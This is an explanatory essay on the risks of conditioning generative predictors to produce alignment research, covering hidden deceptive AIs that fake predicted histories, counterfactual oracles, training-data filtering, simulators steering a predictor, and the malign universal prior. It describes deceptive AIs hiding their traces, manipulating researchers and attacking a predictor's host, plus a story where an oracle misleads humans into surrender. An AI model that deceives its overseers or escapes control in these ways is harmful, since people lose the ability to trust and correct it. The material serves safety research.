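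He thought the order mattered a great deal. The user should first make AI unlikely by mild steps, and only then ask for unusual changes in society, followed by the centuries of research. If the religion comes first, the most likely explanation is that a deceptive AI is behind it. The order that matters is that of the dates in the predicted history, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the user types the conditions in.

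Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the cultural change has a 20% chance of happening within the decade without any AI, and that any harmful AI would stage it. If such an AI has a 30% chance of arising in that decade, the chance that an AI lies behind the change is about 68%. Now suppose a chip shortage, which has a probability of 10%, comes first and cuts the chance of a later AI to 3%. The shortage makes the whole history less likely, which raises the chance that a hidden AI already exists, but the total risk still falls to about 17%. Few AIs would stage the change, so both figures are probably too high, but the comparison between them supports Jermyn's advice.

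He proposed finding the path with the predictor's help, starting with very mild conditions and moving forward perhaps a month at a time, each time looking for a likely and entirely human route away from AI. But the probabilities of these conditions multiply. If each month's condition has a 95% chance given the months before it, a ten-year path has a probability of only about 0.2%. With a baseline of 0.001, that puts the chance of a hidden AI at about 32%, even though no single month looked suspicious.

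### Feeding answers back, and asking many questions

Someone who wants fifty years of research might try to get it five years at a time, by asking for the research of five years from now, conditioning on that research existing today, and then asking for another five years. But five years of research appearing overnight is much less likely than the same research appearing over five years. The next round conditions on ten years of research appearing overnight, which is less likely still. The chance that a hidden AI faked all of it stays the same, so at some point a hidden AI becomes the best explanation. Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability can't grow forever, because the predictor will eventually conclude, correctly, that the research came from a predictor like itself. This doesn't help much, since the predictor may also conclude that the most likely predictor of that kind is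 unsafe.

The user can still read the first answer and use it to choose the next question, because the danger comes only from placing the answer in the predicted world. But if the user leaves the answer out of that world, the predicted researchers start from today's knowledge every time and can't build on what their predecessors found. A subject that needs a long chain of reasoning, with each step depending on the last, will gain little from this approach.

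The user can avoid the problem by dividing the subject into parts and asking about them in parallel, over a short period and under fairly likely conditions. No answer becomes a condition for another question, so the improbabilities don't multiply and each question stays above the floor set by the baseline. It is unclear whether alignment research can be divided this way.

The risk grows with the number of questions. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of coming from a harmful AI, then 100 answers have a 63% chance of including at least one from a harmful AI (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Hubinger and colleagues expect the first bad answer after roughly 1/p questions, where p is the risk per question. They mention comparing similar runs and taking the majority answer, which would help if a bad answer is harmless once outvoted. Majority voting would fail if, for instance, the predictor expects the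 AI to write something that attacks the computer the predictor is running on.

The chances of each answer being bad may not be independent. A user may think there is a 1% chance that harmful AIs are common in the predicted worlds, while the predictor already knows whether they are. Then either almost all 100 answers are bad or almost none are, and the risk of reading any bad answer is still about 1%. james.lucassen and evhub consider this correlation very helpful to the user, but they think an AI could weaken it by leaving as little trace as possible on the internet, which keeps the predictor uncertain about whether the AI exists. The average risk per answer doesn't change, but the answers become less correlated, so a user who asks many questions is more likely to get at least one bad answer.

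### A plan with an easy step and a hard one

Dividing a plan can also be the wrong choice. james.lucassen and evhub consider a plan with two independent steps, an easy one with a 90% chance of success and a hard one with a 10% chance. If their n is 0.9, the baseline is 0.1, a hundred times higher than in the examples above.

If people simply carry out the plan, it succeeds 9% of the time. If the user conditions on both steps having succeeded, in a single question, the chance that the result comes from a world without a manipulative AI is

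0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.081 / 0.181, or about 45%.

If the user asks about the steps separately, the chance of a good answer is 89% for the easy step and 47% for the hard one. Both answers have to be good, so the overall chance is 42%. If the user instead carries out the easy step in reality and asks only about the hard one, the chance is 43%.

Splitting the question is worse here because each separate question carries the full baseline risk. The easy step is so likely that including it in the same question adds less risk than asking about it separately. In the earlier example, with two steps at 1% each, the joint condition was so improbable that separate questions were much better. With a baseline of 0.001, the choice hardly matters for the present plan, since both ways of asking give about 99%.

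All these figures depend on the steps being independent and having fixed chances of success. This doesn't hold for a plan whose main danger is running out of time, because a delay in the first step makes the second more likely to fail.

### A date in the past

Unlike the conditions so far, a past date can lower the baseline probability of a hidden AI. If developers train a predictor only on text written before 2010, for example, the baseline is the probability that a hidden AI existed in 2010. Suppose the predictor puts this at 0.00001 instead of 0.001. A condition with a probability of one in a thousand would then leave a 1% chance of a hidden AI instead of 50%.

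An earlier cutoff leaves less text to learn from, and a predictor trained on little text may be unable to write the textbook. Jermyn thought a cutoff before the internet would probably leave too little to be useful. Hubinger and colleagues also restrict the predictions to the years up to the present. They suggest building datasets now that are large and rich enough to remain useful for training predictors for a long time, so that later users could still choose an early baseline.

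An early cutoff has another advantage, which james.lucassen and evhub call hindsight. By 2026, people know things about the years after 2010 that the predictor doesn't. Perhaps researchers chose one approach over another for a trivial reason, and it later became clear that the neglected one would have worked. A user could condition on their having chosen the neglected one. That choice wouldn't have been unlikely in 2010, so c is high, and the condition is much more useful than what someone in 2010 would have known to ask for. But c is low if the better choice depended on an insight that people at the time were unlikely to have.

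It would be more convenient to train on everything up to 2026 and then ask about a different past, but a predictor trained this way has read a great deal of text that contradicts the request. For example, it may know that no nuclear war took place in 2020 and then be given a 2020 newspaper that reports one. Hubinger and colleagues hope that it would predict how the world would have developed from that date if the war had happened. They admit that it might instead decide that the newspaper is fiction, or that a deceptive superintelligence manipulated the past. The second explanation removes the protection of an early baseline, because the predictor's evidence now runs up to 2026, and an AI that exists in 2026 could have forged a newspaper from 2020.

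Even a predictor trained on nothing written after 2010 may take into account that somebody has built it since then. If it can detect its size, its design and how much text it was trained on, it can infer a good deal about the computers and companies of its time. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might treat its own existence as fixed and predict only histories in which it gets built. Asked about a world with a ban on chips, it would then tend to predict that the ban fails or ends in time for the predictor to be built, which is the situation the user wanted to exclude. Asking only about the years between the end of the training text and the building of the predictor doesn't fully solve this, because the gap might be shorter in other histories and the predictor may lack information about how long it was in this one.

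How serious this is depends on whether a predictor would use such evidence. Training on text doesn't reward it for working out when it was built, and a system that accepted the stated condition could set aside its own origin as it does other facts about the present. But nobody has shown how to ensure that it would.

### Removing AI-written text

Developers could also remove all AI-written text before training. The predictor may then learn that its data never include such text, even though it has learned from plenty of human writing that AIs exist. This filtering is meant to stop an AI's words from reaching the user even when the predicted world contains an AI. It doesn't change the baseline or the chance that somebody builds an AI later. Unlike an early cutoff date, filtering lets developers use recent writing by people.

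Hubinger and colleagues see problems both in filtering the data and in what the predictor learns from it. The filter has to be nearly perfect, because if any AI-written text gets through, the rule "my data never contain AI text" is false and the predictor has no reason to learn it. That is hard to achieve now that AI-written text is common on the web. Even with a perfect filter, the predictor may learn the wrong rule, since nobody understands well how a predictor generalizes from the way its data were collected. It might learn that its data contain nothing a particular detector would flag, and so could still predict an AI that writes in a way the detector misses.

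The worst difficulty would remain even with a perfect authorship filter and a predictor that had learned to expect only text written by people. A hidden AI could persuade a researcher of a subtly wrong theory in private conversation, or pay somebody to publish its idea as their own. The researcher would then sincerely write the paper in their own words, and every test of authorship would correctly identify a human author. The paper would pass the filter and fit the predictor's rule, even though the user wanted to exclude the AI's influence on its content.

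james.lucassen and evhub also consider filtering out text that makes a predictor believe a manipulative AI is likely to exist. This would lower the predictor's baseline directly, but they expect it would also make the predictor less capable. Filtering could also raise c if developers removed the facts that make a condition look implausible. If nothing in the training text rules out a worldwide agreement on AI, a prompt that reports one is less surprising. Hubinger and colleagues add that filtering works only if the predictor doesn't start predicting the filter. A good predictor might notice that whole subjects are missing from its data and conclude that somebody removed them. It would then have to work out who did so and why.

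### An answer nobody reads

A predictor's answer can change the events it describes, as the stock forecast did, and this gives the predictor a way to steer the world. Users could condition on nobody reading the answer. But people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so Hubinger and colleagues fear that the best explanation for an unread answer would be a deceptive AI that has already taken over. They prefer that users commit in advance to drawing a random number each time and leaving the answer unread if a certain number comes up. The users then condition on that number, which makes an unread answer unsurprising.

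The idea comes from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which proposes a "counterfactual Oracle" designed to be safe even if it would manipulate people to escape confinement. A chance event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a score of zero before anybody reads the answer. The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

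They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network learned to predict what profits would be without its forecasts, so its error fell to zero for forecasts nobody read and stayed well above zero for forecasts people read.

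Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this answers the wrong question. Once a user reads the answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, as the user knew when asking. For the company above, a published forecast of 10.5 would come true, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Often several forecasts would each come true if published, and a system that picks one of them influences what happens. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values determined by a predefined rule, so that it has nothing to choose.

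The objection is strong for forecasts about the user's own world. It matters much less for a textbook from a world without AI, since the user never expected to live in that world and only wants to know what its people would write. But Heitzig's proposal doesn't protect against a hidden AI, because it removes the oracle's choice among answers, and the world the oracle describes can still contain other AIs.

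A truly random draw leaves the odds of a hidden AI unchanged because it lowers s and c by the same factor, just as adding a series of coin tosses to the condition would. Most conditions don't leave the odds unchanged. james.lucassen and evhub wonder whether users could also commit to some other helpful action, such as giving up predictors altogether, if a billion-sided die shows a 1. They leave the question open, and the approach could only cover actions that users themselves can promise.

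However, users can condition only on reports that the draw was random. Suppose the required number has a one in a thousand chance of coming up, the baseline chance of a hidden AI is 0.1%, and the predictor thinks one hidden AI in a hundred would rig the generator. The chance of a hidden AI then rises to about 1%, or to 50% if every hidden AI would rig it. A draw that comes up one time in ten could multiply the odds by ten at most, but users would then have to leave one answer in ten unread to keep their promise.

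The number may also give people in the predicted world some reason to suspect that they exist only in somebody's prediction, because they know that users elsewhere ask about exactly those worlds where it came up. They might start acting on that suspicion.

The draw also doesn't rule out AIs that people build for other reasons. Even if nobody reads this answer, the predicted world can still contain a harmful AI that publishes text for the predictor to report. Overlapping predictors can make this worse. Suppose people ask a predictor on Tuesday about Thursday, and it predicts that a harmful AI will appear on Wednesday. If that AI cares about worlds other than its own, the predicted text may be designed to make readers build it sooner, on Tuesday. Another predictor, asked on Monday about Wednesday, is conditioned only on its own answer going unread. In its predicted world, people read Tuesday's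 answer and build the AI that day, so Monday's answer also comes from the AI. With enough overlapping predictors, an AI decades away could influence answers given today.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a related warning. If the chance event hides one oracle's answer, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and describe a world in which people have read the second one's answer. To be safe, the condition has to cover every predictor whose period overlaps with this one's. Those predictors are hard to list, and their owners would need to have made the same commitment. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore generally pessimistic about conditioning on unread answers.

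Developers can also get the same benefit by changing how they train the predictor. The *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* post describes scoring it only on text that already exists, which its answers can't have influenced. This leaves out training on people's reactions to its answers, as the post acknowledges, and might make the predictor worse at describing futures in which everybody uses it. Bengio and colleagues made this idea central to their 2026 design. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset and never from the effects of its answers on the world, so training doesn't reward it for choosing answers that bring about convenient outcomes.

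If this works, it removes the predictor's incentive to steer the world. The predictor could still predict, as part of making accurate predictions, that a hidden AI probably wrote the textbook. Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has adversarially curated the data, and a hidden AI that controls the record breaks that requirement.

### Safer AI methods as a backstop

The last proposal accepts that the predicted world may contain advanced AI and tries to make that AI harmless. The user could condition on every major company building AI by a method that seems relatively safe, such as whole brain emulation, which copies the workings of a human brain into a computer. Hubinger and colleagues ask why anybody who knew such a method wouldn't just use it. They answer that the user can condition on things that are hard to arrange in reality, such as more cooperation among companies and more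 thorough testing.

The user could also condition on news that a method works, without knowing its details. If the predictor is unsure whether the method works, the news raises the probability it assigns to that. If it is certain that the method fails, the news instead raises the probability of a mistake or manipulation. In both cases, the condition gives no information about how somebody built an AI that already exists in secret, so it does not change the baseline.

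The user first tries to exclude AI, then adds that if anybody did build one, the accepted way to do it would be the safer method. This second condition may help if one predictor ends up predicting another, which predicts a third, until the chain reaches a future AI with goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues see it mainly as a backstop because they doubt that anyone currently knows well enough how to align powerful AI.

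Whether the backstop is worth adding depends on where the risk comes from. In the ten-year example, if agreement on the safer method has a probability of one half and would halve the number of harmful AIs built later, using the backstop alone lowers the total risk from 30% to about 15%. Adding it to the 1% disaster raises the risk from 12% to about 18%, because the disaster already removes most of the later AIs, while the lower c makes a hidden AI more likely.

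## How could an AI outside the predicted world influence the prediction?

The conditions discussed so far change which AIs a predictor expects to find in the predicted world. But an AI outside that world, thousands of years in the future or in a distant galaxy, could still influence the prediction by running simulations that give the predictor a reason to doubt where its data come from.

### Nine copies for every original

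Suppose a predictor has read a long record and has to say what comes next. Elsewhere, an AI runs copies of the predictor and gives them exactly the same data as the original until a moment the AI chooses. After that, the original's data depend on the real world, while the copies see whatever the AI shows them. The predictor has to answer before that moment, when it can't tell from its data whether it is the original or a copy. The most accurate answer on average therefore has to allow for both real events and whatever the AI would show a copy.

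If there are k copies for each original and the predictor gives them all equal weight, the chance that it is a copy is k / (k + 1). With nine copies this is 90%, and the probability of any continuation becomes

0.1 × its probability in the real world + 0.9 × its probability in the simulations.

Suppose a user asks whether a research plan will work, and ordinary evidence puts the chance at 95%. Suppose also that nine of every ten predictors given this question are simulated copies, and that every copy will go on to see the plan fail. A predictor that can't tell whether it is a copy will answer 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0, or 9.5%, and the user will drop a good plan. That answer is well calibrated across all ten predictors, but only one of them has a real user, whose plan has a 95% chance of working.

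The copies distort the prediction only if somebody interferes with them. If events in all nine simulations unfold as they would in reality, the answer stays at 95%, even though the predictor is 90% confident that it is a copy. If six of the simulations are like this and the other three show a failure, the simulators control 30% of the prediction, and the answer falls to 66.5%. Simulators who interfere for opposite purposes partly cancel each other out.

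A request for a textbook is more vulnerable to this influence than a yes-or-no question. Human researchers could write the book in a vast number of ways, so any one version has a tiny probability, while simulators who all show the same text concentrate their probability on it. If the system outputs the single most likely continuation, it could choose the simulators' text even when the predictor gives simulations a total probability of only 1%. If the system draws a continuation at random according to its probability, as chatbots usually do, that same 1% means users would get the simulators' text about one time in a hundred. In both cases, the predictor must be able to work out roughly what the simulators would show.

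### Counting observers

Even if a predictor knows that nine out of ten predictors in its position are copies, it needs an assumption about self-location (how to assign probabilities to who or where one is) to decide how likely it is to be a copy itself. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a "bland indifference principle." Someone who knows that a fraction x of observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and who has no information about which group they belong to, should believe with probability x that they are in a simulation. He compares this to a DNA sequence that x% of the population carry and that has no visible effects. Anyone who hasn't been tested should put their own chance of carrying it at x%. He considers the principle easiest to accept when all the observers have exactly the same information, as the predictor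 and its copies do.

Bostrom needed the principle for his simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to reach technological maturity, or almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He writes the fraction of observers who live in simulations as

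f = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

where f_P is the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, f_I is the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and N is the average number that each interested civilization runs. If one civilization in ten reaches maturity, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs 9,000 simulations, then there are nine simulated histories for each real one, and f is 90%. Bostrom expects N to be much larger than 9,000. He estimates that simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could do the whole job in one second with about a millionth of its capacity.

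Bostrom's argument is in one way easier to make about a predictor than about people. For people, he has to assume that a computer running the right program would be conscious, which he admits is somewhat controversial. A predictor is already a program, so a copy of it is another run of the same program and gives the same prediction whether or not either run is conscious.

Bostrom expected the simulation argument to change people's beliefs only slightly, because our best guide to what simulators would do is the ordinary study of the world we see, and we understand little about simulators. More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still recommends brushing your teeth and getting enough sleep, though he adds that considerations about simulation may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do. This fits the arithmetic above, since being confident that one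 is in a simulation changes a prediction only if one also has some idea of what the simulators want. A very capable predictor might have a better idea of that than we do.

### From controlling an AI to attacking one

The idea of influencing an AI through simulations began as something that humans, or AIs on their side, might do. The earliest version known to Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, is a 2007 mailing list post by Rolf Nelson, who had in mind a friendly AI manipulating an unfriendly one. Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and named it "anthropic capture". The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists it as a way of controlling an AI that suspects it might be in a simulation and so behaves in ways its simulators would reward.

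Matolcsi proposes that if humanity eventually builds a superintelligence that does what people want, it could run many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies and leaves its people unharmed, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on. By sparing the humans, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in such a simulation. On average, sparing them gains the AI more than it loses if it puts the chance of being in such a simulation above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

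An outside AI can't influence a predictor by offering it resources, because a predictor has no use for them. But a predictor is easier to influence than an AI with goals, because AIs running simulations only have to affect what it expects to see next and don't need to find out what it wants.

In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argues that a distant superintelligence could simulate so many AIs like ours that a simulation becomes the most probable explanation of what our AI observes. The superintelligence could then change whatever it liked about the AI's most probable surroundings. Yudkowsky expects this to work by default under three conditions. The local AI has to reason about the causes of its observations, including the possibility that it is part of someone's computation. It has to think it likely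 that distant superintelligences care about what happens in our part of the universe and reason in a way that makes such schemes worthwhile. And its behavior has to depend on its beliefs about its surroundings in a way that someone could exploit. Yudkowsky was writing about AIs with preferences, but a predictor meets the last condition almost by definition, since its output is its belief about what comes next.

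No signal travels from the distant superintelligence to the local AI, so the influence is acausal, like that of the hidden AI that stages centuries of research for readers in another world. Yudkowsky stresses that the harm comes from the local AI's own model of distant superintelligences. An AI that never thought about them would be unaffected, however many copies they ran. The distant AI may still have a reason to run the copies if it follows a "logical decision theory." Such an agent treats its choice as the result of a calculation that others can also carry out, so choosing to run simulations also determines what an accurate model of it will predict. It would prefer that the local AI expect the simulations without its actually running them. But a good enough model would predict that it wasn't going to run them, so it may really have to.

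Commenters on Arbital, the site that hosted Yudkowsky's page, were already debating the equal weighting of copies. One, evidently Paul Christiano, called it a "critical learning failure." A system 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of wrong predictions, and he hoped it would learn after the hundredth the general rule that it isn't in one. Another commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, questioned whether the belief is an error. If a distant superintelligence really does run a million copies, nearly every system that believes it is a copy is right, so a process that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one.

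Christiano's argument is convincing when simulators interfere often and somebody checks the results. But simulators could wait for a single important question, and then the predictor's record up to that point would be the same in every copy. No one can check a textbook from a world that never existed, so a user who received the simulators' version would not find an error to correct. The predictor would have to learn from other kinds of questions to ignore simulations, and then apply that lesson to this one.

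### Why a condition doesn't help

In their section on anthropic capture, Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a predictor could come to think it is in a simulation. It might consider this likely from the start, for instance because it expects a future malign superintelligence to run many copies of it, and would then believe it whatever the user conditions on. Or it might consider this unlikely at first, but begin to suspect it when the user conditions on something improbable.

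The formula for a hidden AI covers both cases with new letters. Let q be the chance, before conditioning on anything, that the data come from a simulation whose operator will interfere, and let t be the chance that such a simulation would show the stated condition. As before, c is the chance that the condition comes about naturally.

chance of a simulation, given the condition = q·t / (q·t + (1 − q)·c)

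If the prior probability of a simulation, q, is 0.9 and the condition is equally likely in a simulation and in reality, the probability stays at 90%, so the request was already unsafe without the condition. If q is 0.0001, ordinary requests are fine. But if the condition has a natural probability of one in 10,000 and simulators would be sure to show it, the probability of a simulation rises to about 50%.

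Hubinger and colleagues' example is a lucky result from a true random number generator, which a simulator could easily arrange. This is a problem for the plan to draw a random number to decide whether anybody reads an answer. A hidden AI would have to tamper with the generator, but an outside simulator sets every number in the simulation and can work out from the users' promise which one to show. Jermyn's point about guessing also applies here, since simulators who don't foresee a condition will rarely show it, which keeps t low. But simulators could easily foresee people asking about a world without AI.

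A ban on powerful chips makes a hidden AI less likely, but it doesn't affect outside simulators, who run their computers elsewhere and can include the ban in the data they simulate. A user also can't condition on the data being real, because any statement that it is real is itself data that simulators could also fake.

A past date was the best way to lower the baseline for a hidden AI, but it doesn't work against a simulator in the far future, which can reproduce 2010 as well as 2026. The table uses a condition that has a natural probability of one in a thousand and that both hidden AIs and simulators would be sure to produce. Moving the end of the training text from 2026 to 2010 lowers the baseline for a hidden AI from 0.001 to 0.00001, but q stays at 0.0005.

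| Training text ends | Genuine AI-free history | Hidden AI | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2010 | 66% | 0.7% | 33% |

The earlier date removes nearly all of the risk from a hidden AI and makes the real history more likely. But the simulation's share of the probability also rises, from 20% to 33%, because fewer alternatives remain. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the probability of being in a simulation sets another limit on how unlikely a safe condition can be, and that users cannot change the value the predictor gives this probability. They see only one way conditioning can help, which is to keep conditions as likely as possible. This also limits how far the user can steer the predicted world.

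Treating this floor as fixed may be slightly too pessimistic, because simulators wouldn't find every question equally interesting. Bostrom similarly argues that if some simulations include only a few people in full detail, simulators would probably choose the famous and powerful, who would then have an extra reason to suspect that they are in a simulation. A predictor that forecasts next week's rainfall probably has less reason to suspect this than one that has to write the book on which a civilization will base its most powerful technology.

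### The oracle and the aliens

Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) tells a story in which simulations defeat humanity. He published it two months after proposing a way to save humanity with simulations. In the story, humanity owns a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely their president is, ten years from now, to approve of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in.

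On ordinary evidence, war is the better choice, since the humans would almost certainly win and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the oracle reasons that decisions this important are rare in reality, while a short simulation of only an oracle and its observations takes very little compute. There could be millions of these simulations for every real case, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It also infers that the simulators probably favor the aliens, because it judges the aliens' values to be more common across the universe than humanity's rather odd ones. The simulators would show a disapproving president to any copy of the oracle that recommended war and an approving one to any copy that recommended surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and the humans give up their planets.

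Matolcsi attributes the problem partly to the oracle and the humans having different evidence about where they are. In the story, a farmer who loses his land objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail merely to influence an oracle. The oracle accepts that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but believes he is only a line of text in its observations.

The other mistake is to ask for a probability at all, because the real decision matters far more than any of the simulated ones. If a real decision has a million times the effect of each of nine simulated ones, the real case accounts for more than 99.99% of the total effect, despite being one case in ten. People who care about the consequences should therefore act almost as if they were certain of being in the real world. A predictor can't make this correction by itself, because weighting answers by their importance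 would give it an aim other than accuracy.

Several commenters found the story implausible, and Matolcsi himself doubted that any of it would matter in practice for some time. One commenter thought the oracle was defective, since it performed well in simulations and terribly in the only world its owners cared about. That is a fair description, but the defect arose because its builders succeeded in making it predict its own future observations as accurately as possible, wherever it is.

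### What the simulators gain and what they pay

The possible gain is enormous. Yudkowsky compares the resources needed for the simulations with control over everything a civilization like ours could ever reach, and Matolcsi's simulators gain planets in universes they could never visit.

The computing power simulators need depends on how much they have to simulate. Vazza argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible. Bostrom has replied to such critics that simulators need only enough detail to convince the observers inside. Simulating a predictor that only reads text takes even less detail, because simulators don't have to compute weather, cities or human brains as long as the text looks right. Bostrom doubted that many people live in simulations of a single mind, because it would take about 100 billion of these to hold as many people as one simulation of all human history.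 But a full history contains very few predictors that face a decisive question, so simulations of a single predictor, which take little computing power, could easily outnumber the predictors in full histories.

Simulators may not all push the predictor in the same direction. One of Matolcsi's critics argued that almost any set of goals would give a civilization reasons to acquire computing power, so we can infer very little about a civilization's goals from the fact that it runs simulations. Another pointed out that humans who had won the war might run simulations to counter the aliens'. Matolcsi's proposal for rewarding merciful AIs would add another competing influence, since the people who ran it would want any predictors in their simulations to give good advice. If the predictor can't tell which side is more likely to be simulating it, most of the influence cancels out.

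Matolcsi argues that simulators with different goals would all like a young civilization to hand power to an AI that estimates what the various simulators want and serves them in proportion. This is a concern when the predictor is asked for an alignment textbook, because simulators of every kind might agree to show it a subtly altered recipe for building AI. The predictor would have to work out this common interest and expect simulators to act on it, which is a lot to ask of any system in the near future.

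### Finding the right predictor

Simulators have to know what a predictor has read to run copies of it. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher whose earlier arguments Matolcsi had been trying to answer, raised the same problem in the comments on the September post, though he was thinking of human survivors who want to reach the AIs that defeated humanity elsewhere. If the simulators have N bits of uncertainty, they have to spread their simulations over 2^N equally likely candidates. With ten bits of uncertainty, running nine copies of every candidate takes 9,216 simulations. With 100 bits it takes about 10³¹, and a predictor's training text contains far more than 100 bits of information.

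Matolcsi replied that the copies don't have to be exact. Suppose half of all civilizations succeed in aligning their AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a civilization that fails. A newly powerful AI that knows only this should put its chance of being in a simulation at two thirds, because there are two simulated failures for every real one. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet and the names of its makers. These details are very unlikely in advance, but equally unlikely in a simulation and in reality, so its estimate should stay at two thirds.

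This works only if the simulators' worlds are exactly as varied as the real ones. Soares compared the difficulty to that of gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Someone could easily invent a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backward. Similarly, simulators who made up a plausible present would mostly get one that no real history leads to. If their guesses are spread over 2^D times as many possibilities as reality is, nine simulated copies together count for only as much as 9/2^D of a real world. With D equal to ten, the chance of being in a simulation falls from 90% to under 1%.

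Matolcsi saw no reason for a young AI to understand the range of real worlds better than a civilization spanning galaxies, and thought the simulators could let life evolve on actual planets if necessary. He is probably right that a predictor would struggle to detect a carefully invented record. But if the predictor has read a trillion words, an invented record that is even a thousandth of a bit per word less natural than a real one would fall short by a billion bits, which no feasible number of copies could make up for.

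The objection is weakest against the simulators that worry Hubinger and colleagues most. A malign AI in our own future could copy the record from archives instead of inventing it, and after taking over the world it would also have the computers. Soares's human survivors have resources too, but they don't know which AI to imitate. The AI's copies of the predictor would match the original exactly up to the date of the question, so they would influence the answer in every future that follows from that date, including futures in which the AI never exists. If the chance that such an AI will exist is one in a thousand and it would run 9,000 copies, there are on average nine copies for each original, as in the first example.

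### Does the argument need the universal prior?

Matolcsi's argument depends most on the assumption that the predictor should count copies this way. This assumption also distinguishes it from Christiano's better-known argument about the universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses described by shorter programs. Matolcsi thinks the universal prior isn't essential and has led to distracting questions, such as whether civilizations could arise inside very simple programs, or how the argument can work when nobody can compute the prior. In his version, the simulators can live in a universe like ours and run many simulations, and the predictor needs only reasonable guesses about them.

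He is right that the simulators' motives and methods don't depend on the length of programs, and his version is much easier to follow. But counting copies works only if their number is finite. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many originals and copies, which would leave the ratio between them undefined. Bostrom suggests instead taking the fraction of observers of a given kind within a sphere and finding its limit as the sphere grows. Matolcsi treats the universal prior as another way to weight the observers, though he finds parts of it very strange.

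The choice of weights can change the answer completely. If every copy counts equally, simulators gain influence by running more copies. Under the universal prior, a single simulation could outweigh many others if a short program can specify its location in its universe.

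## What is the malign universal prior argument?

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 as a general method of prediction. It treats every computer program as a possible source of the data and weights programs only by length, giving shorter ones more weight. A predictor that used it would be a general inductor, meaning that it would consider every process that might be generating its data, including processes that contain agents. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is malign, meaning that such agents would come to control the predictions that matter most.

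### Weighting programs by length

Fix a programming language and write the predictor's observations as a string x of 0s and 1s. The weight of x is a sum over all the programs whose output begins with x:

weight of x = sum of 2^(−length of program in bits)

The weight of x is also the chance that a program's output begins with x if each bit of the program is chosen by tossing a fair coin. A particular 5-bit program comes up one time in 32, and every extra bit halves the chance. The sum leaves out programs with unnecessary bits at the end, since otherwise the same program with different endings would be counted more than once.

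To predict the next bit, the predictor compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 to the total weight of those that continue with a 1. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses the string 0101 as an example. Suppose only three programs produce this string. Programs of 5 and 7 bits continue it with a 0, and one of 8 bits continues it with a 1. Their weights are 8/256, 2/256 and 1/256, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. If the next bit turns out to be 1, the two shorter programs are discarded and the 8-bit program has all the weight. Conditioning on a text works the same way, because it discards every program whose output doesn't begin with that text.

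A program's length depends on the language, but only up to a limit. If someone can write an interpreter for language A in 500 bits of language B, then any program in A needs at most 500 extra bits in B. The weights can still differ by a factor of 2^500. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for any string, one can choose two languages that make the ratio between its probabilities arbitrarily large.

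The prior ignores running time. A program that runs for a trillion years has the same weight as a program of equal length that finishes in a second. A short program can therefore simulate billions of years of history from simple laws of physics before it outputs its first bit, without losing weight.

### Why it predicts well and why nobody can compute it

Suppose the shortest program that generates the data is N bits long. It starts with a weight of at least 2^(−N) and keeps it, because it never gets a bit wrong. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1. The predictor makes an error when it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. Each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after N errors at most 2^(−N) is left, and the correct program accounts for all of it. The predictor therefore makes at most N errors, however long the data go on.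 *Learning Universal Predictors* gives the example of a program that generates an endless stream of data, such as an AI movie generator, where the length of the program's shortest version limits the number of errors.

Sterkenburg gives a similar result that also covers data with an element of chance. Here, a predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one quarter gives two. If a predictor combines many others in a weighted average, and one of them starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the combined predictor's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that one's.

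These results limit the total error but not when the errors occur. If N is in the thousands, the predictor could make thousands of errors, and one of them might be on the question its users care about most.

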